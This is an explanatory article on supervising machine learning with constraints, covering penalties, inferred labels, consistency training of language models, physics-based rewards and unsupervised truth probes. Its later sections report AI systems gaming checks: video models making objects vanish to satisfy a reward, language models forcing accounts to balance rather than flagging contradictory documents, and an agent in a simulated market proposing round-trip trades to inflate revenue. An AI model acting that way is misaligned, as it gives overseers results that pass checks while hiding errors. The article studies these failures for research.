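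Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. With ordinary labels, the loss for an example is often −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Developers can add a constraint to the loss, to the labels, or to the finished model's answers.

Suppose a model sorts bank payments into salaries, refunds and rent, and gives one payment probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The money came into the account of someone who only ever pays rent, so this payment cannot be rent. A penalty adds the violation to the loss:

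loss = error on labelled examples + ρ × average violation on all examples.

The violation is the probability of the forbidden answers, here 0.2, and ρ sets its weight. A common variant, the semantic loss, uses the negative log of the probability of the allowed answers, here −log 0.8 = 0.22.

The second method infers labels for ungraded examples and accepts only labels that satisfy the constraint. Suppose a cheap judge marks some payments as salaries and is right at least 80% of the time. The model gives half of these payments a 0.9 probability of being salaries and the other half 0.3, so its average of 0.6 is too low. The program looks for the labels q that

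minimise the average of KL(q‖p), subject to an average q of at least 0.8 for the judge's answers.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the model's probabilities p, so this step is reconciliation with a different measure of distance. The solution multiplies the odds of the judge's answer by the same factor for every payment, here about 3.9, which raises a probability of 0.9 to 0.97 and one of 0.3 to 0.63. The method alternates between computing q and training the model on q as labels, with the loss −Σ q log p.

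The third method corrects the model's answers when someone uses the model. As in a probabilistic program, it subtracts a penalty μ from each forbidden answer's log probability. If μ is infinite, the probability of rent becomes 0, and the other two probabilities become 0.625 and 0.375 after rescaling. The developer can keep −log p as the training loss, or apply the correction during training too and use −log of the corrected probability.

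### Tracking a thrown object without labels

In *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, Stewart and Ermon (2017) trained a network to find the height of a thrown pillow in video frames without using any height labels. They filmed 65 throws with a laptop webcam, which gave them 602 images.

A falling object's height follows a parabola whose curvature depends only on gravity. The network estimated the height in each of five consecutive frames separately. The program then found the nearest parabola with the right curvature, and the loss was

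Σ |ŷᵢ − f(xᵢ)|,

where f(xᵢ) is the network's estimate for frame i and ŷᵢ is the height of the parabola at that moment. In other words, the program reconciled the five estimates and used the size of the adjustments as the loss.

On new images, the network's estimates had a correlation of 90.1% with the true heights, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on labels and 12.1% for random outputs. The rule does not determine which height counts as zero, but this does not affect the correlation.

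This experiment needed no extra terms to exclude degenerate solutions. At ten frames a second, gravity changes how far an object rises or falls between frames by about 10 cm each frame, so a constant output breaks the rule. The network also could not output a memorised parabola, because it saw only one frame at a time.

Stewart and Ermon's second experiment, on people walking across the picture, did need extra terms. At a constant speed, a person's positions over time lie on a straight line, but so do the outputs of a network that always gives the same position. Without safeguards, the network always learned to do that. Stewart and Ermon therefore used the loss

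distance from the nearest straight line − 0.6 × standard deviation of the outputs + 0.8 × excess beyond the range 0 to 10.

The second term rewards varied outputs, and the third stops the variation from growing without limit. The resulting correlation was 95.4%, while a network trained on labels reached 80.5% because it overfitted the 11 recordings. However, the researchers converted the outputs to pixels with a separate scale and offset for each recording, so the network had not fully learned to locate a person.

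The third experiment used the rule that whenever the video game character Peach appears in an image, so does Mario. A Peach network and a Mario network that always answer "yes" obey this rule, so Stewart and Ermon added terms that rewarded varied answers, a balanced mix of answers, and the same answer when an image was reflected. The Mario network could still satisfy the rule and the added terms by answering "yes" when both characters or neither appeared. To exclude this solution, they made each network base its answer on a single small region of the image.

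Excluding constant outputs may not be enough to find the right answer. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find a quantity that stays constant as an object moves, hoping it would be the object's energy. One term of the loss penalised changes over time, and another required the quantity to differ between trajectories. The R² between the learned quantity and the true energy was 0.71 for a thrown object, but below 0.001 for a pendulum and a weight on a spring. The constraint does not uniquely identify energy, because a thrown object's horizontal speed and any function of the energy also stay constant. Adding a small term that used the true energy at the start of each trajectory as a label raised R² to at least 0.996 in all three cases.

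Writing a suitable constraint also takes expertise. In *Adversarial Constraint Learning for Structured Prediction*, Ren, Stewart and colleagues (2018) replaced the formula with a simulator that generates valid outputs. A second network learned to distinguish simulated pendulum swings from the first network's estimates, and the first network learned to make its estimates harder to distinguish. Those estimates had a 96.3% correlation with the true positions in a real video, compared with 96.6% when training used a hand-written constraint. The researchers still had to set the simulator's swing length to about 12 frames, which they had worked out by watching the video.

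### Turning error rates into constraints

Supervisors often have labels that are easy to get, as well as rules. The labels may come from people or from simple programs, such as one that marks a film review as positive if it contains the word "wonderful". If the supervisor knows roughly how often each source is wrong, that knowledge can also serve as a constraint, though not a structural one.

In *Constrained Labeling for Weakly Supervised Learning*, Arachie and Huang (2020) look for labels that would give every source its stated error rate. Suppose four payments need labels. The first judge marks payments 1 and 2 as salaries, the second marks 1 and 3, and the third marks 1 and 4. The supervisor knows that each judge has made exactly one mistake. Of the 16 possible sets of labels, four differ from the first judge's answers in one place. Two of those four also fit the second judge, and only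 one fits all three judges. It labels payment 1 as the only salary.

A majority vote would give the same result here. But if two more people copy the first judge, "salary" wins three of the five votes on payment 2, which is wrong. The feasible set stays the same, because the copies only repeat an existing constraint.

In general, let yᵢ be the true label of example i, equal to 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and let wᵢ be a source's answer. The source's error rate over n examples is

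ε = (1/n) Σ [wᵢ(1 − yᵢ) + (1 − wᵢ)yᵢ].

This is a linear equation in the unknown labels, so several sources give a system of equations, Ay = c. The program starts from random labels and adjusts them to minimise ‖Ay − c‖², keeping each between 0 and 1. It averages the labels from three runs, and the developer can train any model on the averaged labels.

Arachie and Huang prove that, if the error rates are correct, every feasible set of labels is at least n‖A⁺(1 − 2ε)‖ away from the set in which every label is wrong. Here A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, and ε now lists all the error rates. In the example, this lower bound grows from 1.0 with one judge to 1.4 with two and 1.7 with three, out of a possible 2. Adding copies of a judge does not change the bound.

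The researchers tested this in a simulation with ten sources, nine of which were noisy copies of the tenth. Models trained on majority votes were right 50.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. So were models trained with data programming, a method that assumes the sources err independently. Models trained on constrained labels were right 67.5% of the time when the researchers used the sources' true error rates, and 63.0% when they assumed that every source was wrong 40% of the time. When the sources were independent, accuracy was 98.5% for constrained labels with the true rates and 97.8% for data programming.

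Models trained on constrained labels beat the alternatives on all six real datasets, although twice by no more than 0.2 percentage points. The theorem cannot explain these results, because the error rates were guesses, such as 1% for every source of text labels. On two of the datasets, the model trained on constrained labels did better even though those labels were less accurate than the ones from the best alternative.

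### Limits instead of exact rates

A supervisor is more likely to know that a judge is wrong at most 15% of the time than to know the exact error rate. *Learning from Weak Labelers as Constraints* (Agrawal, Pukdee and colleagues, 2025) requires only an upper limit on each source's error rate over the examples that source labels. The method assumes nothing about how the sources' errors are related. It alternates between inferring labels and training the model, as in the example with the cheap judge.

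If a source is wrong on at most 15 of 100 examples and the model disagrees with it on at most 15, the model is wrong on at most 30, the sum of the two. This basic guarantee is weak, since a model that copied the source would be wrong on at most 15.

The guarantee improves when sources contradict each other. Suppose one source labels 100 payments as salaries, another labels 100 as refunds, and 20 payments get both labels. Each source is wrong on at most 15 payments, so together they make at most 30 errors. At least one source is wrong about each shared payment, which accounts for at least 20 of those errors and leaves at most 10 outside the overlap. By the same reasoning, the model can disagree with the sources on at most 10 payments outside the overlap. The model is therefore wrong on at most 20 payments outside the overlap and 20 inside it, or 40 out of 180 (22%). If the conflict is ignored,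 the bound is 33%.

Simple models can do better than these worst cases. If a model can only separate two classes with a straight line, the line cannot pass through the middle of a source's examples without disagreeing with the source too often. Every permitted model therefore gives the same answers in the middle. If the best possible model is permitted, the others match its answers there.

Agrawal and colleagues compared their method with others, including Snorkel, on eight text datasets. Snorkel is a widely used program that assumes the sources' errors are independent given the true label. The researchers used 100 correctly labelled examples per dataset to choose the settings for every method. The table gives the average accuracy over all eight datasets, and the results for sorting questions by type and for judging whether film reviews are positive.

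| Method | All eight | Question types | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the 100 correct labels alone | 61.3% | 52.1% | 64.3% |
| Majority vote | 63.4% | 37.3% | 75.7% |
| Snorkel | 59.9% | 33.4% | 71.3% |
| Same error limit for every source | 66.5% | 46.7% | 74.3% |
| Error limits estimated from the 100 labels | 70.5% | 63.1% | 72.5% |
| Correct labels for the whole training set | 80.5% | 66.9% | 81.4% |

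With estimated limits, the method beat Snorkel on seven datasets and majority voting on six. Much of its advantage over majority voting came from two datasets, including the one with question types. The result also depends on the 100 correct labels used to estimate the limits. When the researchers added random errors to the limits, accuracy fell gradually.

### Training language models to be consistent

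In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) used the semantic loss to train language models on rules such as "if a daffodil is a flower, then it is mortal". Suppose a model gives "a daffodil is a flower" a probability of 0.9 and "a daffodil is mortal" a probability of 0.6. If we treat the two answers as independent, the model breaks the rule with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the loss is −log 0.64 ≈ 0.45.

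Training can reduce this loss by raising the model's confidence that daffodils are mortal or by lowering its confidence that they are flowers. A model that rated the "if" part of every such rule false would satisfy them all. Calanzone and colleagues therefore combined the rules with known facts, unlike methods that label statements only by how well they fit together.

They first trained Macaw-Large, a small question-answering model, on facts about seven entities, including animals and plants. They then tested it on 12,636 facts about 85 entities. In the table, the F-measure shows how well the model identifies true facts. The last column gives the share of rules the model obeyed, counting only rules whose first statement it accepted.

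| Method | F-measure | Rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| No further training, answers corrected by a logic program | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Training on facts | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Training on facts and rules | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Most of the training facts were false, so the model trained on facts alone learned to answer "false" to almost everything. The rules prevented this, but they helped less when there were more facts. With 75% of the available training facts, training on facts alone reached an F-measure of 0.97, slightly above the 0.95 reached with rules.

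A second experiment, on Llama-2-7B, shows why the choice of rules matters. Training on facts and implications raised the model's F-measure on unseen facts from 0.27 to 0.98. But it then answered a statement and its negation consistently only 1% of the time, down from 34%. It may have learned to answer "true" to nearly everything, which would score well if most of the test facts were true. When Calanzone and colleagues added rules about negation, the F-measure was lower, at 0.75, but consistency under negation was 82%.

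Training on six general classes, including dogs and boats, also made the model better at judging the properties of particular kinds of dog or boat, raising its F-measure from 0.21 to 0.72. However, its consistency score for reasoning backwards from a false conclusion to a false premise fell from 0.84 to 0.59. Calanzone and colleagues warn that training on incorrect rules can make a model less consistent and less fluent.

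### Constraints in training and in use

In the first Macaw experiment, adding rules during training worked better than correcting the untrained model's answers. *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) compares these two approaches more generally, for rules that limit which labels an example can have. It measures a model's error by the average probability the model gives to wrong labels.

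A penalty reduces the need for labelled data. It steers training away from models that often break the rule, and the developer can detect those violations on unlabelled examples. With fewer plausible models left, the developer needs fewer labels to find a good one. But the penalty can also favour a less accurate model, even if the rule is always true. If f₀ is the most accurate model available, the penalty can increase the error by up to

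ρ × (violation of f₀ − smallest violation of any available model).

A correction applied in use can repair a model that breaks the rule, but it does not reduce the need for labelled data. Suppose a developer is choosing between two models with the following average probabilities, and each model gives the same probabilities for every example.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 0.80 | 0.78 |
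| Wrong but allowed labels | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Forbidden labels | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Error plus violation (ρ = 1) | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Probability of the correct label after correction | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The penalty selects model B because it rarely breaks the rule. With a correction, model A is much better, because the rule can remove most of its mistakes. Wang and colleagues show that, for the same reason, training with the correction switched on can find a better model than adding it afterwards, although this training often takes a lot of computation.

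If the rule is always true, the correction never increases the loss. If the rule has exceptions, some amount of correction helps only if the model breaks the rule more often than the truth does. For a model that breaks the rule with probability V, when the truth breaks it in a share V₀ of cases, the correction reduces the average loss (−log p) by at least

V(1 − e^(−μ)) − μV₀.

With V = 0.20 and V₀ = 0.02, this is largest when μ = 2.3, a tenfold penalty. Excluding forbidden answers completely would be a mistake, because the model would assign zero probability to the right answer in 2% of cases.

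A developer can combine the two methods by training with the correction applied and adding a small penalty for breaking the rule. Wang and colleagues prove that this can beat ordinary training if the correction helps on its own and the penalty is small enough. But if the rule is always true and the correction removes every forbidden answer, there is nothing left to penalise. A heavy penalty for breaking an imperfect rule can also make a later correction useless. For instance, if the true answers break the rule 5% of the time and some available model never breaks it, the correction becomes useless once the penalty weight ρ reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

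### Rewards for obeying physical laws

Developers of video generators have begun to reward models for obeying physical laws, partly because human raters notice only obvious violations. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, trained a model called OpenSora on videos of objects falling, flying and sliding on ramps. In all of these motions, acceleration is constant. A separate program estimated the velocity v of each part of the picture, and the training penalised

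‖vₜ₊₁ − 2vₜ + vₜ₋₁‖²,

which is zero when acceleration is constant. Stewart and Ermon's constraint specified the acceleration due to gravity, but this one allows any constant value, including zero. The model found that it could satisfy the constraint by making the objects vanish.

Le and colleagues prevented this with a second term, called mass conservation, which compares the appearance of each frame with a simulated video of the correct motion. In the table, lower errors are better, and the last column averages the improvement over five measures.

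| Training | Position error | Velocity error | Acceleration error | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the physical reward | 0.110 | 0.279 | 3.32 | |
| Constant acceleration only | 0.106 | 0.274 | 2.53 | 8.1% |
| Constant acceleration and appearance | 0.096 | 0.263 | 3.04 | 9.75% |

The version that made objects vanish had the lowest acceleration error, and its average improvement was nearly as large as the full method's, so a developer who looked only at these scores could easily have missed the problem. The remedy is also closer to a label than to a physical law, because it requires a correct video for each example.

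In *PhysRVG*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for keeping objects close to their paths in a real video. The model learned to produce simple straight motion and avoid collisions, so the researchers gave more weight to the frames around each collision. On their own test videos, the final model misplaced objects by an average of 15 pixels, compared with 103 for the best other model they tested. This comparison favours their model because it uses nearly the same measure as the training reward. On the physical common sense score of VideoPhy-2, an outside benchmark, its lead was much smaller, at 0.44 to 0.41.

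Rewards based on a single real video can also penalise correct answers. *Aligning Physical Reasoning and Video Generation via Coupled Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that its reward can give a lower score to a plausible continuation that differs from the real one. Rewards for visual quality can be satisfied trivially by suppressing motion. According to the survey *Video Generation Models* (2026), they tend to encourage this because they favour sharp, stable pictures.

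Scientific models allow a more direct test because the governing equations are known. In *PIRF*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models that generate solutions to five equations from physics, such as those for water flowing through porous rock. The reward was −‖R(x)‖², where R(x) is the amount by which the output x violates the equation. The table gives the mean squared violation.

| Equation | Training data | Before the reward | After the reward |
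|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.011 | 0.201 | 0.0017 |
| Darcy flow | 16.4 | 18.3 | 1.3 |
| Helmholtz | 1.10 | 2.88 | 0.17 |
| Poisson | 1.20 | 4.84 | 0.19 |
| Kolmogorov flow | 14.0 | 206 | 19.3 |

In four cases, the model's outputs violated the equation less than the simulator's solutions it had trained on, but that does not make them more accurate. When Yuan and colleagues trained the whole network for a long time, its solutions for porous rock developed unnatural empty regions. In Kolmogorov flow, the version with the smallest violation had visibly distorted swirls. Yuan and colleagues reduced these problems by training only the layers that handle fine detail, stopping early, and averaging the new parameters with the original ones. They checked by eye that the solutions still looked realistic.

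Penalties and corrections also do not ensure that a model obeys a law over long periods. Bukowski and colleagues nudged each step of a simulated motion back towards its starting energy, as estimated by a network. The predicted positions were accurate, but the energy fluctuated 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as in the true motion. These ratios are large mainly because the true energy is almost constant. For the pendulum, the predicted motion's energy fluctuated by about 0.02, while the energies of different swings covered a range of about 14.

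*Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026) compares a penalty with a rule built into the model's structure. The penalised model kept its energy closer to the true value at first, but the error grew without limit over 2,000 steps. A model designed to nearly conserve a learned form of energy remained stable throughout. But after training on objects that attract each other, it could not predict how objects that repel each other would move, even though energy is conserved in both cases.

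## Answers that satisfy every constraint and are still wrong

Constraints are useful in supervision only if few wrong answers satisfy them and the AI system has not learned to produce those few. But some constraints allow wrong answers as readily as right ones, and a system rewarded for satisfying constraints may learn to do so with wrong answers.

### Swapping true and false

Suppose a supervisor has 1,000 statements and knows that some pairs must have the same truth value, while others, such as a statement and its negation, must have opposite values. With enough of these rules, the supervisor can sort the statements into two groups, one entirely true and the other entirely false. But the rules don't show which group is which, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves every rule satisfied.

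People who are right only 60% of the time can settle the choice between the two ways of labelling the groups. The supervisor picks a statement at random, asks someone whether it is true, and counts the answer as a vote for one of the labellings. By Condorcet's formula, the majority of 25 votes is right 85% of the time, and 67 votes are enough for 95%. The supervisor can usually stop sooner by waiting only until one labelling leads by eight votes, which takes 37 votes on average. Each vote changes the odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so a lead of eight puts the odds in that labelling's favour at 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1.

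The same 67 votes would be enough for a million statements, because the rules leave only one thing to decide. The vote also still works when people share misconceptions, as long as the supervisor asks about a new random statement each time. Even if everyone is wrong about the same 40% of the statements, each random statement has a 60% chance of being one that people get right.

The supervisor needs more votes when the grouping contains errors or when the rules don't connect all the statements. If the grouping is wrong for 20% of the statements, and people's mistakes are unrelated to those errors, each vote is right 56% of the time and the supervisor needs about 190. If instead the statements form ten sets with no rules connecting them, each set needs its own votes, and the supervisor needs about 1,600 in total for a 95% chance of getting all ten right.

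### Looking for truth inside a model

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used a rule with this symmetry to look for knowledge inside language models. They wanted to find what a model represents as true, even when its output is false, without anyone having to know the answers. They turned each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's internal activity for each. They subtracted the average activity for all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and did the same for "No", so that the word itself would matter less. Then they trained a simple probe to turn the activity into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the two statements are true, by minimising

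(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always answers 0.5 would satisfy that rule, so the second term penalises indecision. It adds 0.25 for that probe and nothing for one that gives either statement a probability of 0.

The probe averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When Burns and colleagues put absurd answers before each question, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's did not fall. But correct answers before the question had a similar effect, so the extra text may have confused the model without leading it to imitate falsehoods.

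The loss stays the same if the probe swaps true and false. Burns and colleagues therefore scored both versions against the correct answers and reported the better one. They point out that a supervisor could in principle do without those answers by joining two statements with "and". If the probe puts the two statements in opposite groups, exactly one of them is true, so the combined statement must be false. Whichever group the probe puts it in is the false one.

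Even with this symmetry broken, many other labellings satisfy the rule. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions gives a labelling that satisfies it perfectly. Let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of zero, because its two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. For 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such labellings, and the loss does not favour the true one.

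The proof does not show which labelling a probe will learn in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the texts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many identified the added word perfectly. In another experiment, each text included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. The results would fit equally well if the probes had learned only whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer.

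In a third experiment, the examples described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, but her opinion about the text in question was never stated. Almost half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies but did well on other topics.

Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a model would be as consistent as truth. Farquhar and colleagues reply that there is good reason to expect a model trained on human writing to represent what many different people believe, and that each person's beliefs may also be consistent. Adding more logical rules would remove features like "Banana" but might not remove beliefs that are consistent but wrong.

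The rule also seems to have contributed little to the original results. In Burns and colleagues' tests, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. A method that ignored the rule and used only the direction in which the activity for "Yes" and "No" differed most was right 70.1% of the time.

### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization, or ICM, adds a second requirement. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for labels that are mutually predictable, meaning that the model could guess each one from all the others. For labels yᵢ on examples xᵢ, the score is

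α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ and all the other labelled examples) − number of broken rules,

where P is the model's own probability and α sets the balance between the two parts. Random labels score badly because nothing about the other examples helps to predict them. Giving every example the same label makes the labels easy to predict, so the rules have to exclude that degenerate solution. One rule is that two different answers to a mathematics problem cannot both be right. Another is that if response A is better than response B, then B is not better than A.

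Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the program starts with about eight random labels and repeats four steps:

1. It picks an example, usually one that a rule connects to examples it has already labelled.
2. It gives the example the label that the model considers most likely in view of the others.
3. If two labels now break a rule, it tries every permitted combination for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
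4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

The last step lets the program recover from poor early labels. Wen and colleagues found that starting with eight wrong labels reduced final accuracy only moderately. The model has already learned how people use the words "true" and "false", which probably explains why the search rarely ends with the two swapped.

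The table compares the accuracy of Llama models trained on labels from different sources with the best result for Burns and colleagues' probe.

| Task | Probe | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem right? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
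| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

Human judges did much worse on the blog posts. Wen and colleagues report that their five annotators' labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate. The consistency rule was that if post A is more likely than post B to be written by a man, B cannot be more likely than A. Anyone who chooses one post has already rejected the other, so following this rule is no evidence of skill.

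ICM's success came mostly from the model's knowledge and less from the rules. Removing the rules made the results on common misconceptions only moderately worse. But when the task was comparing responses, the search without the rules almost always gave every example the same label.

ICM cannot find a standard that the model does not already have. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the right choice was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. A coherent set of labels based on ordinary literary quality would satisfy every rule, so ICM could identify the right set only with information from the person who had the preference.

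The method also worked on a larger scale. Wen and colleagues used it to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with that reward model. The reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus scored this assistant, on average, as highly as one trained with high-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. In direct tests, the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on the method's labels.

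### Testing the methods on less convenient data

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test data make such methods look better than they are. In these data, truth is often the most prominent difference between the examples, half of the examples are true, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these advantages. In place of ICM, they used a method that needs less compute, in which a model labels the examples several times, each time seeing its previous labels. Earlier work had found that these labels are about as accurate as ICM's. They also tested Burns and colleagues' probe and several related probes.

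The first challenge adds a distraction to the task of choosing between a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. The text mentioned that a professor agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation in one solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and an unusual verb tense by less than 2.

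On real political statements, nearly every method gave labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts, even though the question was about factual correctness. Only some combinations of many probes avoided this. A supervisor who checked these labels for consistency might find nothing wrong, because labels that follow political leaning can also be consistent with each other.

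The second challenge is an unbalanced dataset. A supervisor looking for malicious computer commands will usually have many safe examples and few malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75 at ranking malicious sequences of commands above safe ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another probe was trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as whether one is larger than another, which anyone can label easily. It scored 0.87 on the larger of two models but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

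The third challenge mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, which had no right answer. The researchers looked for methods that would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions, but all the methods were roughly equally confident about both.

Canavan and colleagues then tried combining many probes, and adding labels from easier tasks to the consistency loss. Both sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably. Even these results somewhat overstate how well the unsupervised probes would work in real use, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true". In real use, the supervisor would need human votes to decide this, and might not notice that a probe had learned something other than truth.

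### Right sums from wrong digits

A network can also obey a correct rule while misidentifying the things the rule applies to. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits and adds them, and training checks only whether the total is right. If the training examples are 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 5 = 7, 4 + 3 = 7 and 4 + 5 = 9, six ways of reading the digits give all four correct totals.

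| Reads 2 as | Reads 3 as | Reads 4 as | Reads 5 as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| **2** | **3** | **4** | **5** |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 7 | 2 |

The four equations do not determine the four unknown digits, just as the balances in the chemical plant did not determine the recycled flow. Every example adds an even digit to an odd one, so the network can raise its reading of both even digits and lower its reading of both odd digits by the same amount without changing any sum. More pictures of the same four sums would not help. The mistake appears only when the task changes, as when a network that uses the fourth row is given 2 + 4, reads it as 3 + 5 and answers 8.

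The developer can exclude the five wrong readings in several ways. Adding 2 + 4 = 6 to the training examples is enough, because no other row of the table gives that total. A single labelled picture of any of the four digits is also enough. Training the network to give products as well as sums works too, although one product may not be enough, because a network that swaps 2 and 3 still gets 2 × 3 right. Another rule may help only partly. For example, requiring the first digit to be even leaves three of the six readings.

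The previous section described two tested remedies for similar shortcuts. Bukowski and colleagues used energy labels, and Stewart and Ermon restricted each network to a small region of the picture. Adding a few labels for the intermediate steps is usually the simpler remedy, because the developer does not have to foresee which shortcut the network will take.

### Systems that make the check pass

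The wrong answers described so far passed because the constraints allowed them. An AI system that knows about a check can also change its answers to pass it.

The way an AI system makes its answers obey a rule affects how many of them are right. In the four-option example from the first section, about 41 of 100 sheets were right, 8 were wrong but obeyed the rule, and 51 broke it. Suppose an AI system fills in the sheets with the same accuracy. If it starts again from scratch whenever a sheet breaks the rule, and its new errors are independent of the old ones, 84% of the final sheets will be right. It could instead repair each sheet that breaks the rule by keeping one of the options it marked as true, chosen at random, or by picking any option if it marked none. Every sheet would then obey the rule, but only 62% would be right.

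The repaired sheets are better than the originals, of which only 41% were right. But the supervisor can no longer see which 51 were doubtful. A supervisor who still expects 84% of the passing sheets to be right will find more than twice as many errors as expected. So the supervisor should collect the system's original answers and reconcile them separately.

Bookkeeping allows many such repairs. Each entry in double-entry accounts adds the same amount to both sides, so the books still balance when an entry is in the wrong account or records a sale that never happened. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models, none among today's strongest, turn invoices, bank statements and contracts into accounts. The best model produced an exactly correct balance sheet in 46% of cases.

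Tumpati and colleagues found that 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the right accounts and amounts cited the wrong documents. Checking totals cannot detect this kind of error. Telling the model to cite documents carefully reduced the rate by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents reduced it by 26.4 points.

The researchers also had a program calculate the balance sheet that followed from a model's own entries, show the model how this differed from the balance sheet it had reported, and let it revise its answer once. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for three models.

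But some sets of documents contradicted each other, for example because an invoice had the wrong total. The right response was to report the contradiction and leave the balance sheet empty. After the feedback, the three models' rates of identifying the contradiction fell by 13, 17 and 52 percentage points. There were only 23 such sets, so the drops amount to about 3, 4 and 12 cases, and the smallest could be chance. Tumpati and colleagues argue that showing the models a mismatch encouraged them to make the figures agree when they should have questioned the documents.

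Other bookkeeping tests suggest that stronger models still have this problem. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* describes AccountingBench, a test made by Penrose Labs, which sells accounting software. Popular models did badly at closing the books of a real business. A newer test has 160 tasks that accounting professionals wrote for ten fictional companies. According to Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria, and no model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly in all eight attempts. Some models noticed a discrepancy early on but then left it out of the final entry or contradicted it, and such an entry can still balance.

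### Real invoices for pointless trades

The clearest case of optimisation against a measure comes from *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), a simulated market in which AI agents ran two coffee farms, two roasting companies and two shops that negotiated and traded with each other. When the researchers gave both rival roasters a revenue target, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed that they sell goods back and forth at inflated prices. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted.

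Suppose two coffee roasters each have coffee that cost $1,000 and sell it to the other for $5,000. Each records $5,000 in revenue and $4,000 in profit, and now owns coffee that it values at $5,000. Both sets of books balance, and every invoice matches a real delivery, yet neither company is better off.

To prevent the false profit, the simulation ends by reducing the value of unsold coffee to the market price. It calculates that price without counting trades between companies that have sold to each other. In the example, this would remove the $4,000 profit if the coffee's market value were still $1,000, but it would leave the $5,000 in revenue, which was the target.

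### What rules and random checks still catch

Constraints are still useful because they exclude many errors with little effort and leave a system fewer ways to cheat. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) measured this in *Priced, not passed*, using 30 synthetic Brazilian companies whose accounts each had two defects. One defect broke a formal rule, such as the rule that entries must balance, and the other required judgment to detect, such as a personal expense recorded as a business cost. A simple rule-checking program caught the first kind in 28 of the 30 companies. It caught none of the second kind because it had no rules for them.

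The better of two AI agents found 58% of each kind of defect. It missed many that the program caught easily, although it could have run the same program. These scores may be too high, since the agents had access to a file with information about the defects. Theodoro and Theodoro calculated that adding the agent's findings to the program's would reduce the expected cost of errors from 9,140 to 5,073 reais per company.

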